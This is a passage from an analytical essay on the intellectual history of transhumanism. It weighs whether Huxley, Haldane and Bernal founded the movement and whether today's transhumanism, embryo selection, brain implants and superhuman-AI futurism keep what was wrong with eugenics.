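Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a *Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983, calls the supposed connection with Huxley a "misconception". In her view, his transhumanism was about people creating a better environment for themselves. She and More left Huxley's essay out of *The Transhumanist Reader*, their 2013 anthology of more than forty pieces.

The historian Elise Bohan agrees with them. Her *A history of transhumanism* (2022) traces early versions of transhumanist thinking to the Scientific Revolution. Dunér reports that Bohan discusses Haldane and Bernal but leaves Huxley out, calling the suggested link between his use of the word "transhumanism" and the modern movement an "error". Dunér adds that Bohan based this conclusion on remarks by More and Vita-More. They know their movement well, but they also claim to have founded it, so a historian should want other evidence.

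Bohan's own criteria are a better test. She lists core themes of modern transhumanism, including a scientific worldview, conscious evolution, the acceleration of evolution, concern about risks to human existence, and the belief that posthumanity is possible and desirable. Dunér argues that Huxley belongs in the history by this standard, and she is clearly right on most of the list. In 1917 Huxley was already drawing graphs that showed evolution speeding up once mental abilities mattered more to survival than bodily ones. He also feared that humanity might destroy itself through stupidity.

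Posthumanity is harder to find in Huxley. Nasser Zakariya, who studies rhetoric, argues that Huxley's "trans-" meant crossing the boundaries between nations, cultures and fields of knowledge, and that Huxley did not use it to celebrate "endless human plasticity". Dunér replies that Huxley hoped for "the eugenic transformation of man's genetic nature", and thought human nature might change as much as reptiles did when they evolved into mammals.

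*Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* supports both sides. Dunér quotes Huxley's statement there that nothing obviously prevents human abilities from being pushed beyond their present upper limits. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, the political theorists Bell and Taillandier cite the same book to show that Huxley insisted there are insurmountable barriers to what humanity can biologically achieve, and that he refused to expect the species to divide. Zakariya is wrong if he means that Huxley wanted only cultural change. But Huxley never used the word "posthuman", and Dunér concedes that he "never quite did leave humanity behind". Bohan's inclusion of Bernal is less odd, because his brains in cylinders fit this part of her list much better.

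The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls Huxley, Haldane and Bernal the three "prophets of transhumanism" because they expressed ideas in the 1920s that later became prominent in the movement. This is a sound claim about similarity. Dunér goes further, treating transhumanism as a "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of a desirable future that a community shares and acts on, and arguing that it grew from Huxley's personal vision between about 1960 and 1990. Some of her parallels are striking. For example, Huxley described life as following an "anti-entropic course", and More named his philosophy after "extropy", the opposite of entropy. But she warns that such similarities do not show that More got the idea from Huxley.

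Transhumanists usually trace their movement to much older sources. Ettinger's 1972 account runs from Gilgamesh through Nietzsche to Ettinger himself. Max More suggested a new calendar starting from the publication of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* in 1620. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, stressed the movement's roots in Enlightenment rational humanism in his 2005 paper *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. He credited Huxley with the word "transhumanism" but did not explore his ideas. He also wrote that after the Holocaust the goal of creating a better world through a centrally imposed vision had become "passé".

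This ancestry also rests mostly on similarity, and the similarity is weaker than in Huxley's case. Enlightenment thinkers wanted to improve people by reorganising society, and Dunér argues that they could not yet think of humanity as an unfinished biological species. Bell and Taillandier largely agree. They accept that Condorcet, Diderot and Godwin discussed human improvement, but find that transhumanism took its modern form only after Darwin, and especially after biologists, including Haldane and Huxley, combined natural selection with Mendelian genetics. Critical Posthumanism summarises the work of Coenen, who also counts Haldane and Bernal as forerunners, along with H.G. Wells. A history that includes Condorcet should therefore discuss them in some detail too.

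Embarrassment about eugenics may explain some of the neglect. Dunér thinks an equally important reason is that people who believed they were living through an unprecedented change had little interest in their predecessors. Ettinger complained that Wells served up "a very thin soup" on superhuman potential.

### From the species to the individual

The historian of science Alison Bashford argues that transhumanists' accounts of their own history now leave out eugenics. By Dunér's account, the only real difference she sees between Huxley's project and theirs is that Huxley wanted to improve the species, while today's transhumanists want individuals to be free to improve themselves. She sees continuity because eugenics never depended entirely on state compulsion and could also work through private decisions. Philosophy for Life's *The neo-liberal eugenic society* quotes her as saying that a "choice-oriented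 eugenics" is already more or less normal, with couples selecting sperm donors and ending pregnancies after prenatal diagnosis.

The literary scholar Andrew Pilsch reads Huxley in the opposite way. His *Transhumanism* (2017) describes the movement as one heir of a longer tradition he calls evolutionary futurism, which treats technology as a force that makes the human organism evolve. Dunér reports that Pilsch sees Huxley's 1957 essay as the first to make the individual the central unit of transhuman evolution. Pilsch therefore holds Huxley partly responsible for the "hyperindividualist" transhumanism of later writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

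Huxley's essay supports Bashford's view, since he wrote about the whole species transcending itself. Dunér also notes that Pilsch offers little support for his claim. Pilsch's claim has some basis, though, because from the mid-1940s Huxley wrote more about personal fulfilment and less about planning by experts.

There is plenty of evidence that the movement later turned to the individual. The first issue of *Extropy* asked readers whether they wanted to be an Übermensch, Nietzsche's word for a higher kind of human being. Max More rejected any philosophy that celebrates the progress of intelligent beings while condemning each of them to death. He also developed the idea of "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's body at will. Huxley showed much less interest in personal immortality. Nazi and Soviet rule had discredited state planning by then, and during the 1950s genetic counsellors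 came to accept that they should serve the client and not the population.

Collective eugenics survived among transhumanists into the 1970s. In 1973 Esfandiary, whom later transhumanists honour as a pioneer, called it "primitive" to leave reproductive decisions to individuals. Bell and Taillandier describe his plan for a World Child Center, sponsored by the United Nations, where experts would select cells to "decrease the quantity and increase the quality of newborn life". The phrase resembles Huxley's in the 1957 essay. It was mainly the Extropians who abandoned collective eugenics, and Bostrom later moved partly back towards it. He thought libertarian principles suited reproduction less well than other areas of life, and wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones.

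Bashford exaggerates when she treats the modern focus on the individual as the only real difference between these writers and today's transhumanists, because the movement's politics changed too. Haldane and Bernal thought capitalism had to be abolished before humanity could be transformed. Bell and Taillandier show that liberal versions replaced this socialist one during and after the Cold War, as the movement's centre moved from Britain to the United States. Huxley defended liberal science against the Soviet model. Esfandiary expected computer networks to make governments unnecessary, and More wanted markets and private contracts to replace them. Bostrom kept both states and markets, but wanted stronger international control of dangerous technologies.

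Even so, nearly all of these writers expected more from changing human biology than from designing better institutions, and they gave a leading role to a scientific or technical elite. Bernal's ruling scientists are an extreme example of such an elite.

Dunér explains the continuity by what the historian Nathaniel Comfort calls the "eugenic impulse", the wish both to relieve suffering and to perfect human beings. The impulse is not evil in itself, and its form depends on the politics and science of the time. In 1935, for example, the eugenicist Herbert Brewer proposed that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived by artificial insemination from a selected donor. Bostrom speculated in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy.

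The phrase describes this similarity well, but it cannot show that transhumanists descend from Huxley in particular. Dunér finds the same impulse in modern medicine and among people who have never heard of transhumanism. If the impulse is that widespread, transhumanists could have picked it up almost anywhere.

### The line to artificial intelligence

The case for descent is much weaker for AI futurism, the expectation that superhuman AI will transform or succeed humanity. Dunér mostly leaves AI out of her study. Haldane and Bernal wrote before the digital computer, and neither predicted machines that think. Bernal's cylinders contain human brains, and the inhabitants of Venus in Haldane's *The Last Judgment* are biological descendants of humans. According to Bell and Taillandier, computing and AI did not join biology among transhumanists' main interests until the early Cold War.

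The best-documented link is the physicist Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged a debt to Haldane and Bernal in his 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*. Max More included the book in his 1990 list of books that embodied Extropian ideas. Dyson also took part in the L5 group, formed in Arizona in 1975, as did the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Many of the group's members later joined the Extropians' conferences. Readers of Haldane and Bernal were therefore in contact with people who imagined machine successors. But this contact does not show that Moravec's best-known scenario, in which computers simulate human minds, came from Bernal.

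Other evidence is weaker than it looks. In 1962 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that humanity had invented its own successor, the computer. In a 1992 essay he called Bernal's book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made", but this does not show that he got the idea from Bernal. Bell and Taillandier say that Haldane and Bernal had a "huge influence" on later futurists, but the example they give is the sociologist James Hughes, who in 2004 called transhumanists "descendants of Haldane". This shows that a transhumanist claimed Haldane as an ancestor, but not what the movement learned from him.

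At least two writers on computers drew directly on Huxley. In *The Moral Society* (1971), John David Garcia cited him on humanity taking charge of its own evolution, and predicted that people would gradually merge with machines. A year later the computer scientist John Kemeny started from what Huxley and Wells had written about symbiosis, the close association of two species, and argued that humans and computers now lived in symbiosis. Both men added machines to what they took from Huxley. Huxley had admired an early mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1933, but he thought of it as a device for saving mental labour.

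Kurzweil's scheme of history closely resembles Huxley's three phases of evolution, each faster than the last. Kurzweil's epochs run from physics and chemistry through biology and brains to the merging of human intelligence with technology, and end with intelligence spreading through the matter of the universe. Dunér points out the likeness but offers no evidence that Kurzweil borrowed from Huxley, and by then anyone could have learned about accelerating evolution from Toffler. The two schemes also end differently. Huxley thought only human beings could make further progress, so he would have seen a future that belongs to machines as a failure. Dunér therefore treats wholly non-organic successors as a break with Huxley's vision.

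AI futurism has much clearer links to modern transhumanism than to the writers of the 1920s. Bostrom came out of the Extropian circle and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he warned that AI more capable than people could threaten human survival. Bell and Taillandier describe how philanthropists drew on his work and put more than $300 million into AI safety from 2015 onwards.

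Bostrom also argued that preventing human extinction could justify overriding national sovereignty. Haldane had similarly wanted a world government because he thought modern weapons had made nationalism too dangerous. But the predecessor Bostrom acknowledged was Eric Drexler, who wrote about the dangers of nanotechnology in 1986.

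## Whether the eugenic past counts against transhumanism and AI futurism today

Critics who use this history against living transhumanists usually have in mind an argument that few of them spell out. They reason that the founders of transhumanism were eugenicists, that today's transhumanists and AI futurists keep what was wrong with eugenics and not just some of its vocabulary, and that their ideas are therefore wrong or at least suspect. The Christian magazine Seen & Unseen states only the conclusion: "Transhumanism is just eugenics in a new guise."

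The claim that transhumanism's founders were eugenicists is true of Huxley and doubtful for Bernal. Haldane shared the aims of eugenics but did not support the eugenic policies of his day. The founders' views also matter less than they seem to, because whether transhumanists today are open to the same criticism depends mainly on whether they have kept what was wrong with eugenics.

### What an idea's origin can show

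An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the genetic fallacy. Huxley's snobbery is no evidence about whether a drug can slow ageing, or whether people would be better off living to 150.

If eugenic ancestry were enough to condemn transhumanism, it would also condemn human genetics and the welfare state. Fisher and Huxley were both eugenicists, and nobody proposes to give up the modern synthesis or genetic counselling on that account. In *The sinister return of eugenics*, the philosopher John Gray (2022) quotes William Beveridge, an architect of the welfare state, who wrote in 1906 that men unemployable through "general defects" should suffer "complete and permanent loss of all citizen rights", including fatherhood. Gray also notes that the New Statesman, which published his article, endorsed "the legitimate claims of eugenics"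 in a 1931 editorial.

Still, it takes less evidence to show that an idea is suspect than to show that it is wrong. The eugenicists were confident, well-educated people who thought they knew which human qualities were worth having, and they were mistaken about much of the science. Anyone who meets the same confidence today has reason to examine the proposal behind it more carefully, but the history cannot replace that examination.

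Dunér warns that people often use the label "eugenics" to end the conversation. The label has also come to cover very different things, which may all be objectionable, but for different reasons. Nautilus' *The Return of a Discredited Pseudoscience* (2026) applies it to forced sterilisation, but its examples of a eugenic revival also include Donald Trump's remarks about the genes of two would-be bombers, a claim by the US health secretary that measles rarely kills healthy people, and Elon Musk's use of an insulting word for people with mental disabilities.

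### What critics think has survived

Gray sees a "direct line" from early twentieth-century eugenics to transhumanism, clearest in Huxley. The evidence of influence is patchier than that, but Gray's main objection doesn't depend on a direct line. Gray asks who gets to say which human beings are better, and by what standard. In Gray's account, Huxley never doubted that improved people would have brains like his own. Gray's counterexample is General de Gaulle's daughter Anne, who had Down's syndrome and died at twenty. Her father called her "my joy". The capacity for love may matter more to a good life than cleverness does. Gray thinks transhumanists repeat Huxley's mistake by taking human betterment to mean producing superior people like themselves.

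This is a good objection to anyone who wants to set one ideal for everybody. It works less well against Max More's "morphological freedom", which sets no ideal for anyone else. Gray quotes no living transhumanist to show that all transhumanists share Huxley's ideal.

Mark O'Connell, an Irish journalist with a doctorate in English literature, met transhumanists for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). In its opening, reproduced in Science Focus' *What does it mean to be a machine?*, he says he is not a transhumanist but has "a basic sympathy" with the premise that human existence is "a suboptimal system". He then visits people who freeze the dead, put devices under their own skin or hope to copy minds onto computers. Rachello's review, *Lives of the Immortalists* (2018), describes the outlook O'Connell found as one that reduces a person to a mind and values a mind only for how well it processes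 information.

O'Connell told Literary Hub that reducing human value to intelligence is "extremely dangerous", and called it "a kind of techno-Darwinism" that leads people to accept their own obsolescence. He was criticising an attitude he had met, not judging Huxley, Haldane, Bernal or eugenics. His book is about the present, and Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, complained that O'Connell had little to say about transhumanism's earlier history. Gray began that review with the Russian cosmists, who hoped a century ago to conquer death through science. O'Connell was more careful than Gray about transhumanism's ancestry. He had researched the cosmists too but cut the material, and he told Henderson, in *The best books on Transhumanism*, that he was not sure of "any direct intellectual through-line" from them to today's movement.

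In 2018 the philosopher Susan Levin made a much more detailed comparison, choosing British and American eugenicists because transhumanists find it easy to distance themselves from the Nazis. Some of the parallels are very close. Frederick Osborn, an American eugenicist, wrote in 1968 that greater physical and mental perfection should be "the birthright of every human being". In 2010 Nick Bostrom called a vastly enhanced existence "the birth right of every creature". Hermann Muller expected future people to surpass present humanity by more than humanity surpasses amoebae, and Hans Moravec made a similar comparison with bacteria. Like the eugenicists, transhumanists also want to raise intelligence, make people more cooperative and reduce aggression.

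Many of these similarities are harmless, since most schools also try to make children cleverer and kinder. Levin's examples from public health are more worrying. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover it. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that if safe ways of improving people's moral dispositions ever exist, their use should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". They were concerned with threats to human survival, not sterilisation, but like Holmes they compared a compulsory intervention to an accepted public health measure.

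In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence), cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism (the use of evidence to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). They regard the group as a second wave of eugenics. They argue that its members inherited the first eugenicists' ideas about IQ, and that most of them hope to build a superhuman intelligence.

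The TESCREAL acronym was in circulation before that paper. In 2023, James Hughes, the sociologist who called transhumanists "descendants of Haldane", and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared the thesis behind it to a conspiracy theory. They argued that it treats a loose and politically divided set of people as a single movement and leaves out a left-wing tradition of futurism.

The first part of this reply is sound. The groups share members and donors, but some of those people want superhuman AI as soon as possible and others think it may kill everyone. Critics who accuse both of the same fault need to specify what it is. But the left-wing tradition is a poor defence against the charge of eugenics, because Haldane and Muller belonged to it.

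### Whether free choice makes the difference

Transhumanists usually answer that eugenics was a state programme and that they would leave decisions to individuals. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if parents had made the choices themselves, "the worst transgressions of the eugenics movement would not have occurred". When this position concerns children, philosophers call it liberal eugenics, under which parents may select or enhance and the state imposes nothing.

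There is a good case for distinguishing transhumanism from coercive eugenics. American authorities forcibly sterilised more than 70,000 people in the twentieth century, by Gray's figures, and Sweden did not require consent for sterilisation until 1976. A rule against interfering with another person's reproduction would have prevented all forced sterilisations. Gray accepts that transhumanism typically involves no collective coercion.

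Critics reply, as Bashford did, that eugenics was never only coercive. Diane Paul points out that if people equate eugenics with compulsion, enthusiasts for new reproductive technology can say either that the technology is not eugenics or that it is a benign kind. The British record supports Paul. Parliament never legalised compulsory sterilisation, the geneticists of 1939 insisted that control over parentage be voluntary, and Huxley's donor scheme needed willing couples. The Repository for Germinal Choice, a private sperm bank later set up in the United States, was also voluntary and came close to what Huxley and Muller had proposed. According to Nautilus, it stored sperm from Nobel laureates and other leading thinkers.

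So choice alone does not separate transhumanism from eugenics. But this is a point about definition, and even if voluntary eugenics counts as eugenics, critics still have to say what was wrong with it. Someone can think a sperm bank for Nobel laureates was vain and rather silly without putting it in the same class as forced sterilisation.

Levin's better answer is that some defenders of enhancement do not really leave the matter to choice. Savulescu and Guy Kahane hold that parents have a moral obligation "to create children with the best chance of the best life". Savulescu has also argued that once the technology exists, failing to improve a child's capacities harms the child just as a stunting poison would. States already stop parents from poisoning their children, so if the comparison is right, it is hard to see why states should let parents decline enhancement.

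A moral obligation is not a law, and Savulescu says that respect for freedom is the best protection against abuse. John Harris, another prominent defender of enhancement, has attacked compulsory moral enhancement. Max More says that transhumanists all support personal choice, so it would be unfair to hold him to Savulescu's view of parents' duties. Levin's argument therefore works against particular authors, but it does not show that everyone who wants to enhance people must end up forcing them.

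### Three cases

Transhumanists disagree so much that it is easier to test particular proposals for the faults of eugenics than to test the whole movement. Historical eugenicists selected who would be born and ranked people's worth. Many also relied on coercion, and nearly all wanted an educated elite to decide what counted as improvement.

| Proposal | Selects births | Ranks human worth | Coercion | Elite control |
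|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents choose embryos for intelligence | Yes | Arguably | Not by law | Partly |
| An adult chooses a brain implant | No | Depends on the reason | No | Partly |
| Companies build superhuman AI | No | In some versions | In effect, yes | Yes |

#### Embryo selection

Couples having IVF often have several embryos and must decide which to transfer. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA, add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants, and give the parents a predicted score for a trait such as intelligence. American companies already sell these tests, and well-known Silicon Valley investors have backed some of the companies. Embryo selection is the closest thing today to what Haldane and Huxley had in mind, because it works through reproductive technology and doesn't require officials to control whom people marry.

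The geneticist Adam Rutherford, whose book on eugenics Gray was reviewing, calls eugenics "a busted flush" that cannot deliver what it promises. The genetics of even eye colour is complicated and not fully understood. Gray added in 2022 that nothing then known suggested anyone could raise the IQ of future generations. This argument is a reason not to pay for a test that doesn't work, but it doesn't count against one that does, so it weakens as the predictions improve. Haldane's 1938 case against German sterilisation had the same limitation.

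Parents who choose the embryo with the highest score can reasonably say that they are not ranking human worth, because they want an advantage for their child and would have loved any of the others. Some disability rights advocates answer that selecting against a trait expresses a low opinion of the people who have it. Whether the choice ranks human worth depends largely on what the parents believe, but a market in which intelligence is a main selling point relies on the measure of quality that eugenicists favoured most.

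No law makes anyone use these tests. Parents might come to feel that they had no real choice if everyone else's children had been through selection, but similar social pressure already leads parents to choose private schools. Companies decide which traits to score, and access depends on price. Most parents are not trying to improve the national population, as eugenicists were. But when philosophers defend selection by its benefits to society, as Bostrom did when he argued for subsidies, their reasoning clearly resembles Huxley's.

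#### Brain implants

Getting a brain implant as an adult doesn't select births or change anyone's heredity, so the charge of eugenics can only be about the reasons for wanting one. O'Connell discussed one such reason with Gaffney (2017) in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*. Musk had proposed a "neural lace", a fine mesh over the brain that would connect it to computers, because he expected AI to make humans obsolete unless they merged with it. O'Connell thought this made sense only to someone who already believed that the value of thought is computation, a view of what it means to be human that he called "dangerously reductive".

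O'Connell may be right about Musk. But a paralysed person could want the same device in order to move a cursor by thinking, and that wish doesn't depend on any theory of human worth.

The more common complaint is about who would benefit. O'Connell told Henderson that cognitive enhancements would probably go to Musk or the investor Peter Thiel and "not you or me". Gray fears a world split between a rich, long-lived few and a mass of "disposable, dying deplorables". *Thinking Machines* (Dublin Review of Books, 2017) quotes one prominent transhumanist's reply from O'Connell's book, that the most extreme inequality is "between people who are alive and people who are dead". That is true, but it doesn't help people who could not afford to extend their lives.

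In *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (2017), the historian Patrick McCray makes a related complaint that does not fit easily with the eugenic charge. He argues that Bernal and Huxley imagined changes that could benefit society as a whole, while the Californian transhumanists of the 1980s and after cared about perfecting themselves. This is too kind to Bernal, who was ready to keep most of humanity in a zoo, but the turn to the individual was real. McCray objects that rich individuals now neglect the population, whereas the eugenicists were willing to sacrifice individuals to it. Both can be wrong, but for different reasons, so a critic can object to expensive implants without appealing to the history of eugenics.

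#### Superhuman AI

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) uses "digital eugenics" to mean doing away with biological humans, either by uploading minds to computers or by building autonomous AI to replace them. Torres grants that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups within the human species to dominate, whereas the futurists who favor digital eugenics want a new species to take over.

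Torres says the idea of AI replacing humanity has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports meeting many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, some of whom consider it unethical to have human babies. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on AI as humanity's "worthy successor". Torres also cites Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. But Thiel then said yes, and added that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

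Regardless of how many people hold this view, it ranks beings by worth, and more drastically than Huxley did. If intelligence is what gives a being its value, and machines will have more of it, then human beings are dispensable. The closest precursor is Bernal rather than Galton, because Bernal imagined improved beings who might have to "reduce the numbers of the others".

Coercion and elite control are also greatest in the case of superhuman AI. Parents can decline an embryo test and adults can decline an implant, but nobody can decline to live in a world with superhuman AI once it exists, and a few companies are deciding whether to build it. So the proposal that has least to do with heredity shares the most troubling features of eugenics. Calling it eugenics adds little to the case against it, because replacing humanity without asking would be monstrous whatever the history of transhumanism.

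People who work on AI safety mostly want to prevent that outcome, but they face the charge as well. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and the researcher Serena Oduro start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity in general. They argue that AI safety researchers do something similar when they count some harms as catastrophes and racism as mere "bias". Following Gebru and Torres, Silva and Oduro attribute this to the field's eugenic roots.

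One study used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

These striking figures result partly from how the papers were classified. Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one class. They defined ethics to include discrimination, and safety to include misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics. They would reply that the safety field itself draws the line there, which is their point. Even so, the count cannot show why the field draws it there. Race was the focus of only 254 papers in the whole collection, and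 more than half of those appeared at three small ethics conferences. Machine learning researchers seldom write about race, and the great majority of them have nothing to do with transhumanism.

Ranking harms is also different from ranking people. Silva and Oduro quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who considers the replacement of humanity by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Unlike a eugenicist's concern, Hinton's fear covers everyone, though someone can dispute his ranking on the evidence or object that it gives an excuse for neglecting people whom AI is harming now. The paper's more useful complaint is that most leading AI companies' safety frameworks set no level of racial discrimination at which the company must act, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do address discrimination. The other companies could change that without taking a view on where their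 ideas came from.
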